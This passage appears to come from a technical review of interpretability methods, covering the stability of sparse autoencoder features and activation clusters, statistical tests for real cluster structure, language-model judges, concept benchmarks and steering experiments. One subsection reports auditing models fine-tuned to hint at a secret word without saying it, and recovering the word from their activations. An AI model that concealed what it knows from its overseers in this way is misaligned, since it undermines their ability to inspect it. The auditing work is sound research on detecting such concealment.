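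Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, to estimate how often each feature reappears in other runs. Under their looser criterion, a feature reappears if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder vector in the other SAE. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Of all the features, 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training text, about 8% were still unstable.

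The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

Individual unstable features don't reappear across runs, but the set of directions they span together largely does, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. An SAE can find the same plane in different runs but learn different directions within it, much as the loadings in a mixture of factor analyzers can rotate. The researchers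 note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. Clusters could behave similarly, with every run finding the same evenly filled area but dividing it differently.

Usage made an even bigger difference in a study of SigLIP2, a model that represents images and text in one space. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each. The average matched cosine was only 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 across the 512 most heavily used features from each run, which carried about 99% of the total activity. An average over all features can therefore make a dictionary look almost random even when the features that carry nearly all the activity are consistent across runs.

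Very small dictionaries also learn mostly the same features when retrained. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs to cluster sentences that reasoning models write while solving problems. For one model, they retrained a 15-feature SAE five times. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean similarity was 0.886. They take this as evidence that the categories come mainly from the activations rather than the seed.

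*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that larger SAE dictionaries are simply less trustworthy. It proves that if activations are sums of a few fixed features, then SAEs of increasing size should recover more of those features, starting with the most common, provided each SAE allows a suitable number of features to be active at once. In two models that represent whole texts as vectors, about 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions.

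These findings are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's if the common features persist and most of the added features are rare and vary between runs. The percentage of shared features would then fall even as the number of reliable features rose.

Peng and colleagues found that k-means clusters only got smaller as their number increased, while large SAEs kept about as many broad features as small ones and added narrow ones. K-means can't keep a broad cluster alongside the narrow clusters that divide it, because it assigns each activation to only one cluster. A researcher who wants both needs a tree of clusters.

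### A method designed for consistency

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement between seeds to the encoder. An SAE's encoder estimates all the coefficients for an activation in a single step, often poorly. Training uses these estimates to adjust the dictionary's directions, so the directions end up with errors too.

Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation x, it searches for the nonnegative coefficients a that minimise

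½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σ_j a_j

where the columns of W are the directions, b is a fixed offset and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes most coefficients zero, but it also shrinks the others. ConSDL therefore keeps the same features active and re-estimates their coefficients without the penalty. It then updates the dictionary, with a further penalty on very similar directions that are active for the same input.

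Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Across seeds, ConSDL's matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the coefficients of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the SAE averages, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure, so the improvement is mostly in the coefficients.

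A consistency score can be misleadingly high when a dictionary contains many near-copies, because they make matches easier to find. In one test on CLIP, a vision model, removing the penalty on similar directions raised the matched cosine from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were then near-copies of others, compared with one with the penalty. Comparisons of clusterings by matched cosine should therefore also check for near-identical prototypes, although Exemplar Partitioning rules these out by keeping exemplars farther apart than the threshold.

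ConSDL takes more computation than an SAE. All four models have activations of only 768 numbers, and Choi and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

### Changing the input

Once the prototypes are fixed, an activation changes cluster only if it crosses a boundary. The distance from an activation x with nearest prototype p to the boundary with another prototype q is

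(‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖²) / (2‖q − p‖)

If p = (0, 0), q = (6, 8) and x = (3, 0), the distance from x to the boundary between p and q is (73 − 9)/20 = 3.2, so no shift shorter than 3.2 can move x into q's cell. The activation's safety margin is the smallest such distance over all the other prototypes, and researchers can compute it without a second run.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, directly measured how altering an image changes its cluster assignments. They ran k-means separately at several layers of an image classifier and described each image by the sequence of clusters it falls in. An image in cluster 2 at one layer, 5 at the next and 1 at the last has the path 2→5→1. Path agreement is the share of layers at which an image and its altered copy fall in the same cluster, averaged over all images.

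Before testing stability, they checked whether paths could reveal a known fact about a network. They trained a small classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, usually adding a red patch to the cats and a blue patch to the dogs. The classifier scored 96.5% on similar test images but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned the colours and hardly anything about the animals.

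Kroeger and Bindschaedler then clustered 10,000 images at four layers, and three paths covered almost all of them:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Nearly all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Nearly all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The paths therefore recovered the planted shortcut. In these paths, images with odd colours shared the red images' clusters until the last layer. The test was easy because one cue determined almost everything and the first three layers all made the same two-way split. The researchers chose three clusters for the last layer after trying different numbers and repeatedly finding a third group.

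Their main stability test used a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into four hair colours and bald. To measure how much of its decision the paths capture, they trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to guess the classifier's answer from the path alone. They call the share of correct guesses faithfulness. With five clusters in the last layer, faithfulness was 71% using that layer alone and 81% using the whole path. It rose to 88% with 10 clusters and about 90% with 15, then levelled off. The earlier layers on their own gave 78%.

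Kroeger and Bindschaedler's headline figure for path agreement under random noise is 96%. With a noise standard deviation of up to 0.10, agreement was at least 97% and the classifier's accuracy was at least 99%. At 0.25, agreement was 90% and accuracy was 93%. At 0.50, accuracy was 73% and agreement fell below 40%, where it stayed at higher noise levels. These tests count accuracy on unaltered images as 100%, although the classifier gets only 87% of its test images right, so the accuracy figures probably measure how often its answer stayed the same.

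With 96% path agreement, up to 16% of the images could still have a different path. The hair-colour paths have four layers, and an average change rate of 4% per layer adds up to 16% if no image changed cluster at more than one layer. Path agreement is also not corrected for chance. In a layer with five equal clusters, random assignment would give 20% agreement.

Moving the picture lowered agreement more than mild noise did. Rotations of up to 10 degrees lowered it to 91.6%. Adding shifts of up to 5% and size changes of up to 10% lowered it to 77.4%, while the classifier's accuracy was still 90.4%.

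Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the gap as an early warning that the network's internal processing changes before its answers do. The gap may also come from k-means, which draws boundaries even through evenly filled parts of the space, so an activation can cross one without any change in how the network processes it. Inserting the activations from before and after the crossing into the network, as Janiak and colleagues did with blends of two activations, would show which explanation is right.

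### Following clusters through the layers

A path also links clusters in different layers. In the hair-colour network, two paths for grey hair differ only at the first layer the researchers clustered. One contains men and women in pictures with a yellow or pink tint, and the other contains men in formal suits with darker grey hair. A difference between layers can therefore mean that the network has merged two kinds of picture, rather than a fault in the clustering.

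The method scales to larger networks if researchers cluster only some of the layers. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers of a vision transformer into 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which gives 800,000 possible paths. Only 28,712 occurred, and the 100 most common covered 17% of the images. If the layers' assignments were unrelated and the clusters were equal in size, any 100 paths would cover about 0.01%. Unequal cluster sizes explain part of the difference, but the clusters of different layers are still strongly related.

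An earlier study used the Gemma Scope SAEs to show that features match well between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. SAEs agree much less when their seeds differ, so some of that match may come from the shared seed. A fair comparison between layers needs a different seed for each layer's SAE.

### Matching regions in two models

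Rumbelow used round trips to compare Gemma-2-2B with Llama-3.1-8B, before and after instruction tuning. The dictionaries came from the last token of 1,176 harmful requests and 1,176 harmless ones. As before, a harmful region is one that contains only harmful requests.

When Gemma's harmful regions were mapped to Llama and back, 19% returned to the same region before tuning and 44% did after, averaged over every pairing of a Gemma layer with a Llama layer. The rate for all regions fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.4%. Tuning therefore seems to have made the two models treat harmful requests more similarly without making the models more alike in general.

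The tuned Gemma best separated harmful from harmless requests at layer 18, and the tuned Llama at layer 17. Of the 37 harmful regions at Gemma's layer, 25 (68%) reappeared at Llama's. To estimate how many would reappear by chance, Rumbelow kept both sets of regions but shuffled which prompt in one model was paired with which in the other. In 2,000 shuffles, an average of 2.9 regions reappeared, and never more than 11, so the observed match is well beyond chance.

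The rise from 19% to 44% is harder to interpret because the set of harmful regions also changed. Before tuning, these regions held between 2% and 23% of the harmful requests, depending on Gemma's layer, so the 19% applies to a small and perhaps unusual part of those requests. After tuning, harmful regions held 99% of the requests at Gemma's best layer.

The rate also depends on the direction of the trip. Each region has only one exemplar, so at most one region of the other model can return through it. Gemma's 37 harmful regions could all return, because Llama divided the same requests into 91 regions. In the opposite direction, a harmful request could land only in Gemma's 37 harmful regions or its 6 mixed ones, so at most 43 of Llama's 91 regions (47%) could return, even if every Llama region fitted inside a Gemma region. Reporting both directions would help to distinguish a real disagreement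 from a difference in how finely the models divide the same requests.

### When stable clusters aren't groups

Statisticians have long used stability to choose the number of clusters, k. They cluster repeated samples with several values of k and keep the value whose results vary least across samples. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) describes this as a popular method and reviews the theory behind it.

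Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that, for large samples, a clustering method's stability depends only on the quantity it minimises, such as the total squared distance in k-means. The method is stable if a single clustering achieves the minimum and unstable if several tie, because small differences between samples then determine which one it returns. Simon's *Stability of Clustering* (2007) states the result for k-means as an if-and-only-if condition.

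K-means can be stable even when the activations don't form groups. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best two clusters are the left and right halves, and the best three are the thirds. Every k has a unique best clustering, so k-means would be stable for every k.

Stability can also point to the wrong number of clusters when the data does contain groups. Suppose three equally large, tight groups lie at 0, 4 and 9. With k = 2, merging the groups at 0 and 4 adds clearly less error than merging those at 4 and 9, so the clustering is perfectly stable even though there are three groups. If the groups were at the corners of an equilateral triangle instead, all three possible mergers would add the same error and k = 2 would be unstable. Both cases have three groups, so the difference in stability comes from the symmetry. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is poorly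 suited to choosing the number of clusters.

Their theorem assumes that the method finds the true minimum. K-means with thousands of clusters almost never does, and leader clustering doesn't minimise anything. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many imperfect solutions in which training can end. Instability in practice may therefore come from the search for a minimum, even where the best solution is unique. The examples still carry over to activations, because an uneven cloud of points without any groups can have a unique best division.

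Some evidence supports using consistency as a test. Choi and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features and compared several methods under 16 sets of conditions. The agreement between a method's runs correlated with how well it recovered the true features, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. But these activations were constructed as sums of a few directions, so we can't tell from this result what happens when there are no true features to recover.

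Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although automatically written labels for the features could still score well. For SAEs, then, comparing seeds revealed a problem that the label scores did not. The equivalent test for clusters would use random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If regions built from those vectors matched across orderings as well as Rumbelow's did, the matched cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 would reflect the overall shape of the activation distribution rather than groups within it.

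## Whether the clusters are concepts: labels, judges and interventions

A clustering can come out the same on every run and still divide evenly spread activations arbitrarily. Researchers can look for four other kinds of evidence that clusters are concepts, roughly from weakest to strongest: the activations form separate groups, the groups match labels that people already use, a reader recognises what the members share, and the network behaves differently when a researcher moves an activation from one cluster to another.

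### Whether there are any groups

The most common check is the silhouette score. For an activation x, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that a value near 1 means x is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means x lies near a boundary, and a negative value means x may belong to another cluster. The score of a clustering is the average over all activations. For example, if the clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {8, 10}, the activation 2 has a = 1.5 and b = 7, so its silhouette is 0.79. The average over all five activations is 0.80.

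Data without groups can also have a high silhouette score. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k-means splits them in half, the average silhouette is 0.63. In many dimensions, data without groups would usually score much lower, so no fixed score separates real groups from arbitrary ones. *LASA* (2026) avoids part of this problem by not using a clustering algorithm to choose the groups. It groups a language model's activations once by language and once by meaning, and calculates a silhouette score for each grouping at every layer.

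Random partitions are too easy a comparison for k-means. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) ran k-means on features of language models' mathematical reasoning, for 40 combinations of model and problem source. The average silhouette was 0.204, and in all 40 cases k-means scored higher than all 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. The paper concludes that the features contain stable cluster structure. But k-means would also beat random partitions on the evenly spread activations, where a random division into halves has a silhouette of about 0, because k-means puts nearby points in the same cluster whether or not the data contains separate groups.

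The gap statistic compares the real data with reference data that have no groups. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) sets out the steps. The researcher clusters the real data with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and records W_k, the spread within the clusters. The researcher then does the same for B random reference sets and calculates

Gap(k) = (1/B) Σ_b log W*_kb − log W_k

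where W*_kb is the spread within the clusters of reference set b. The rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s_(k+1), where s_(k+1) allows for random variation between the reference sets.

Suppose half of a large sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half between 9 and 10, while the reference data are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The gap is −0.89 for one cluster, 3.22 for two and 2.88 for three, so the rule picks two. If the sample were also spread evenly between 0 and 10, every gap would be about 0 and the rule would pick one. The silhouette can't be used to pick one cluster, because it needs at least two.

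The gap statistic's result depends on the reference data. A common choice spreads each coordinate evenly over its observed range. If the real activations lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, this reference fills the whole square, and the gap rises from 0 for one cluster to 0.92 for two, so the rule finds groups in an unbroken line. Aligning the reference with the data's principal components fixes this example, but not one where the line bends. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) reports that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters and can fail when they differ in density. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) states that no reference distribution suits every case in two or more dimensions.

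SigClust uses a single Gaussian as the reference. It splits the data in two with k-means, then divides the points' total squared distance to their own centroids by their total squared distance to the overall mean. It compares this ratio with the ratios from simulated Gaussian data with the same covariance. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, SigClust almost always detects two real groups if the sample is large enough.

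However, data can differ from a bell curve without forming groups. In one dimension, the best split of a bell curve gives a ratio of 0.36, while the best split of evenly spread data gives 0.25. A large, evenly spread sample would therefore count as significantly clustered.

*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, had the same problem. It compressed 27 features of each khipu with UMAP and ran HDBSCAN, which produced three clusters with a silhouette of only 0.062 in the original features. When the study shuffled each feature separately, which destroys any relation between features, the same procedure gave an average silhouette of 0.259, so data with no joint structure produced clearer clusters than the real khipus did. The real clusters only weakly beat a bell-shaped reference, and the study attributes this to lopsided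 features with many zeros. Activations can be lopsided too, so researchers who cluster them should compare their results with both shuffled and bell-shaped data.

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compared k-means centroids of word vectors with random points of matching covariance. Across ten clusterings with up to 1,000 clusters, one measure of the centroids' geometry stayed within two standard deviations of the random points, while another exceeded them by 4 to 69. The centroids therefore have structure that their covariance doesn't explain, but this structure need not consist of separate groups.

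*Clustering without clusters* (2026) argues that researchers have mistaken continuous processes for discrete states because k-means kept putting centroids in similar places. It tests reproducibility against a useful baseline, the distance between points drawn at random from the same data. A similar baseline would help in judging how well the regions of Exemplar Partitioning match between runs.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

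Shuffling is an easy control to run, but its value depends on what the researcher shuffles. *GCI* (2023) concerns networks that process graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. It sorts the graphs into k-means clusters, trains a logistic regression to predict each graph's cluster from the network's last layer, and repeats the test after moving graphs to random clusters. Logistic regression and k-means both draw flat boundaries, so if both use the same layer, the real clusters will be easy to predict even when the activations form no groups.

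Labels from outside the clustering make a better test. In Llama before instruction tuning, up to 53% of the harmful requests fell in regions that contained only harmful requests. When Rumbelow kept the regions but shuffled which requests were labeled harmful, the share dropped to almost nothing in both Llama and Gemma. This is expected, because a region of ten requests would be entirely harmful by chance only about once in a thousand times.

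The two kinds of request came from different collections, so the regions might still reflect wording. To test this, Rumbelow also ran k-means with 161 clusters on the words and word pairs in the requests. Only 27% of harmful requests landed in clusters that contained only harmful requests, compared with 99% or more for the tuned models' regions at their best layers. Simple differences in vocabulary therefore explain only part of the separation.

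In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which contain no learned concepts. In many settings, automatically written labels for the SAE features scored about as well as they did for trained models.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the coordinates of three models and found a clearer difference between trained and untrained versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 after training. A search that used no labels found no coherent features in the untrained models. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to the input vectors, because similar tokens start with similar vectors and random layers preserve some of that similarity.

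Clusters that follow a single word are therefore weak evidence of learned concepts, since an untrained network could produce them too. Many of the regions that Shafran and colleagues found in Gemma follow a single word. Their thematic regions are better candidates for learned concepts. Refitting the mixture to activations from an untrained Gemma would show how many of these thematic regions depend on training.

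### Agreement with labels

Even real groups may not match what the inputs are about. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. Every clustering method it tried chose more than two. It also had a language model name the central image in each of 750 responses from the text alone. One image dominated, and many others each appeared rarely. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of the responses in the data behind the original claim and wasn't the second most common image.

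Rumbelow's main test of agreement with labels uses AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept. A region's score for a text is the highest cosine similarity between the region's prototype and any token in the text. For each concept, Rumbelow picked the region that best separated the training texts with the concept from those without it, then used only that region to score the test texts.

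The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

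Rumbelow tested five dictionaries at layer 20 of the tuned Gemma-2-2B, with two kinds of prototype. The table gives the average AUROC over all 500 concepts.

| Regions | Region averages | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The best result was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE method, which also uses the training texts to pick one feature per concept. A supervised direction, fitted separately to each concept's labelled texts, reached 0.946. Rumbelow took the figures for other methods from AxBench's published results.

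Choosing among thousands of regions inflates the training score but not the test score. With 72 texts of each kind, a useless detector's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 5,796 independent useless detectors would score about 0.68 on the training texts but only about 0.5 on the test texts. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a good detector, but the SAE had more candidates to choose from (16,384). The headline figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of ten test results, but four of the five dictionaries beat the SAE when they used region averages.

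With 5,796 regions, replacing the averages with exemplars lowers the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.832. An exemplar is a single activation, so it also reflects other content in its sentence, while an average cancels much of what the region's members don't share. Exemplars distinguish Exemplar Partitioning from ordinary centroid methods, but they are a disadvantage here.

The scoring rule also ignores the regions' boundaries. A token counts towards a region's score if its activation points in a similar direction to the prototype, even if the token belongs to another region. AxBench therefore tests the dictionary as a list of directions rather than as a partition. With 18,674 exemplars, which are individual activations some distance apart, the AUROC is 0.914, slightly above the SAE's. A large enough collection of raw activations can apparently do as well as a trained SAE on this test without any grouping.

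AxBench's concept names come from automatic descriptions of SAE features. This should favour SAEs, which makes Rumbelow's result more impressive. But it also limits the test to concepts that an SAE found and a language model could describe, so the test can't show whether regions capture anything that SAEs miss. The names are also doubtful, because the SAE features that supplied them detected the named concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.755, compared with 0.911 for features chosen using the training texts.

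A supervised classifier that used only the words in each text scored 0.931, almost as high as the best regions. Vocabulary is therefore enough to recognise most of these concepts, so a region could score highly without capturing anything more abstract.

Detecting a concept in ordinary text would be harder, because most concepts are rare. If the scores of texts with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.937 can catch 86% of the texts with the concept while wrongly flagging 14% of the others. If one text in a thousand contains the concept, only about one in 160 flagged texts will contain it.

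Scoring a text by its best token can also hide how poorly the other tokens match. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared concept directions with human labels for individual words and parts of images. On one collection of images, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored higher than the top 2% of tokens without it. Detection usually worked best with a threshold so strict that only 5 to 10% of the labelled tokens passed it. A direction can therefore show that a text or image contains a concept without showing where most of it is. Clusters could have the same weakness, with a few typical tokens in the expected region and the rest elsewhere.

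Rumbelow's regions and SAE features also mostly pick out different tokens. Rumbelow listed the 100 tokens in a sample that scored highest for each region's prototype and for each feature of a Gemma Scope SAE. The overlap was measured with F1, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total length of the two lists. About a fifth of the regions had an SAE counterpart with an F1 above 0.5 when there were 203 regions, and about a tenth did when there were 20,295. The two methods can therefore perform similarly on AxBench while identifying different basic units.

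### Language models as judges

A judge can assess clusters that have no labels. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used one to test whether a single neuron responds to several distinct things. They chose 50 neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and collected up to 4,096 passages that strongly activated each one. They then used k-means to sort each neuron's passages into 16 clusters by the activity of the other neurons in the layer.

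In each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw ten passages from one cluster, ten from another and a new passage from one of the two. With k-means clusters, it put the new passage in the right cluster 93.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Clusters based on transcoders, which are sparse learned approximations of a layer, scored between 79.3% and 93.7%, so k-means did about as well as the best learned method. But these clusters divide only the passages that most strongly activate one neuron, not the whole activation space, so the result may not carry over to the dictionaries of Rumbelow or Shafran and colleagues.

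In a harder version, the judge saw passages that strongly activated the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, instead of passages from the cluster itself. Accuracy fell to 76.4%, which was still the highest of any method in the comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that a few neurons can explain much of what k-means finds, but they call the result surprising and say it needs further scrutiny.

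Telling two clusters apart is easier than naming either one. The judge only needs to find some difference between two sets of examples, such as punctuation or document type. It doesn't have to work out what the members of a cluster share, or whether passages outside the cluster share it too.

A partition with no real groups could pass the same test with high accuracy. Suppose k-means divides an evenly filled line into 16 equal stretches at arbitrary boundaries. Seven out of eight random pairs of stretches don't touch, so a judge who saw ten points from each stretch in such a pair could easily tell which one an eleventh came from.

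A two-way choice also makes the judge look more accurate than it would be if it had to choose among all 16 clusters. If the judge is right 93.3% of the time against each of the 15 wrong clusters, and its errors are independent, it will prefer the right cluster to all 15 only 35% of the time. The test also used each cluster's strongest passages. In a related test of whole neurons, accuracy dropped when Shabalin and Piotrowski included weaker passages.

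Shafran and colleagues used judges to compare their mixture with SAEs. They took 50 activations for each method and split each activation into parts: a centroid and a local offset for the mixture, or a set of features for the SAEs. The judges decided which parts made sense in context, and the score was the total length of those parts divided by the total length of all the parts. The average score was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for the SAEs.

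The length weighting probably favours the mixture. Each centroid includes the large offset that all activations share, so a centroid with a sensible label scores higher because of length that has nothing to do with the label. The judging also differed, because students assessed the local offsets by comparing an activation's nearest and farthest neighbours, while a language model checked the SAE features against existing descriptions. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its size isn't reliable.

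The same researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether neighbouring regions shared a theme. Of 670 regions, 61% shared one with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. One group of neighbours covered different emotions, such as happiness and surprise.

A label is more convincing if it predicts the response to new inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels this way for neurons in image classifiers. The method takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most, cuts out the parts the neuron responds to and groups these parts by agglomerative clustering, using the silhouette score to set the number of clusters. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, picks a label for each cluster from a fixed list. An image generator then produces new pictures from the label, and the method measures how often they strongly activate the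 neuron.

For one neuron, the clusters produced the labels "small round beards", with a rate of 26%, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 98%. The first label was probably wrong, even though it came from images that activated the neuron. Across one classifier, the average rate was 86% for Ji and colleagues' labels and 58% for the best earlier method's. Part of this advantage may come from filtering, since Ji and colleagues leave out neurons without a clear preference and reject labels that fail the test.

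Researchers could test clusters of language model activations in the same way, by writing new texts that fit a cluster's label and counting how many of their activations fall in that cluster. They would also need to count how many activations from unrelated texts fall there, because otherwise a vague label on a cluster that covers a huge region would pass the test.

### Finding a concealed word

Clusters are most useful if they reveal something that researchers don't already know. Rumbelow tested this on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it. Each had been trained to give clues about a secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without saying it.

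For each model, Rumbelow built a dictionary at layer 32 from 500 game transcripts, using only the two fixed formatting tokens that begin each of the model's turns, so the secret word was never sampled. Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same transcripts and kept the regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original. To interpret a region, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its input vector and the region's average.

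In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those models the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these two models brings the total to 19. The method failed for "rock" and "salt", even when Rumbelow tried six other layers.

Rumbelow already knew the secret word when looking for the best region, but that doesn't make the matches a coincidence. Even if all 121 regions in the largest dictionary were candidates, their top four tokens would cover at most 484 of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The trained models' activations clearly contain information about the secret word, but someone who didn't know the word would have to decide which candidate region to rely on.

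The method is less successful when the region is chosen without using the answer. Rumbelow tried a fixed rule of examining only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained model. This found the word in 13 of the 21 models. It missed "cat", "chair", "cloud" and "blue", although other regions in those models were readable. For "chair", the top-ranked region suggested "Sure" and "OK".

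Rumbelow also gave the top region's tokens to another model whose task was to guess the word. The tokens improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". For "flag", it often guessed "banner".

The choice of layer also matters. "Gold" was the top token at layers 32 and 36, but it ranked in the thousands at layers 20 and 24 and near 90,000 at layer 40. An investigator would therefore need to choose both a layer and a region before knowing the answer.

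### Changing the activations

A readable cluster may still have no effect on what the network does. In Rumbelow's work on refusal, the layers where regions best separated harmful from harmless requests differed from the layers where changing the activations had the most effect.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether their mixture could locate the information that a model uses. For example, when a model is about to name the continent that Paris is in, a researcher replaces part of the activation with the same part from a prompt about Tokyo. If that part carries only the continent, the model should answer "Asia" but still give the right language for Paris. A supervised procedure learns which components of the mixture to swap.

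The benchmark includes three facts of this kind and a multiple-choice task, where the relevant information is the position of the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. DAS, a leading supervised method, learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

| Task | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
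| Gemma: country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama: multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on every task and slightly beats DAS on continents. On multiple choice, it does far worse than DAS and, on Llama, also worse than ordinary principal components, which reach 74.3%.

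Shafran and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma, swapping only the centroids, to separate the effect of the regions from that of the local offsets. Accuracy on the three facts hardly changed, at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, but accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region therefore seems to encode facts such as the continent, while much of the information about the answer's position is encoded in where the activation lies within that region.

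This is some of the best evidence that regions can correspond to distinctions a network uses, because the model's answers change in the predicted way. But Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts, which cover a narrow range of text. They also used labelled examples to decide which centroids to swap, and one fact may involve several centroids. A mixture trained on general text might not have a region for each continent.

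They also used centroids for steering, which means changing activations to push the model's output towards a theme. They gave the model the prompt "I think that" and moved the activation x towards a centroid μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at α = 1 the centroid replaces it. For each of 250 centroids per setting, they tried 15 values of α and sampled eight continuations at each. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the centroid's description. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best α. Ratings of 2 and 1 give a score of 1.33, but a 0 on either rating makes the score 0, so incoherent text scores 0 even if it matches the description.

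On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of SAE features. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although layer 8 was an exception. Telling the model what to discuss worked better than either, as did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. Using mixtures with more regions didn't consistently improve steering.

The comparison with SAEs depends partly on the labels. Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for their centroids but used existing ones for the SAE features. A feature with a poor description would score badly even if it had a strong and consistent effect.

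Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a centroid roughly as you'd expect from its label. It doesn't show that the cluster's boundary affects the network's behavior, because steering with a point some distance from the centroid, or even just across the boundary, might produce the same theme.

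## Whether one cluster per activation is the right description

A cluster can influence a network in the way its label suggests and still describe its members incompletely, because one activation can belong to several concepts at once. "Rouge" is a colour word, a French word and usually an adjective. If its activation is a sum of features for all three, a partition can't group it by each feature separately, because it puts each activation in only one cluster.

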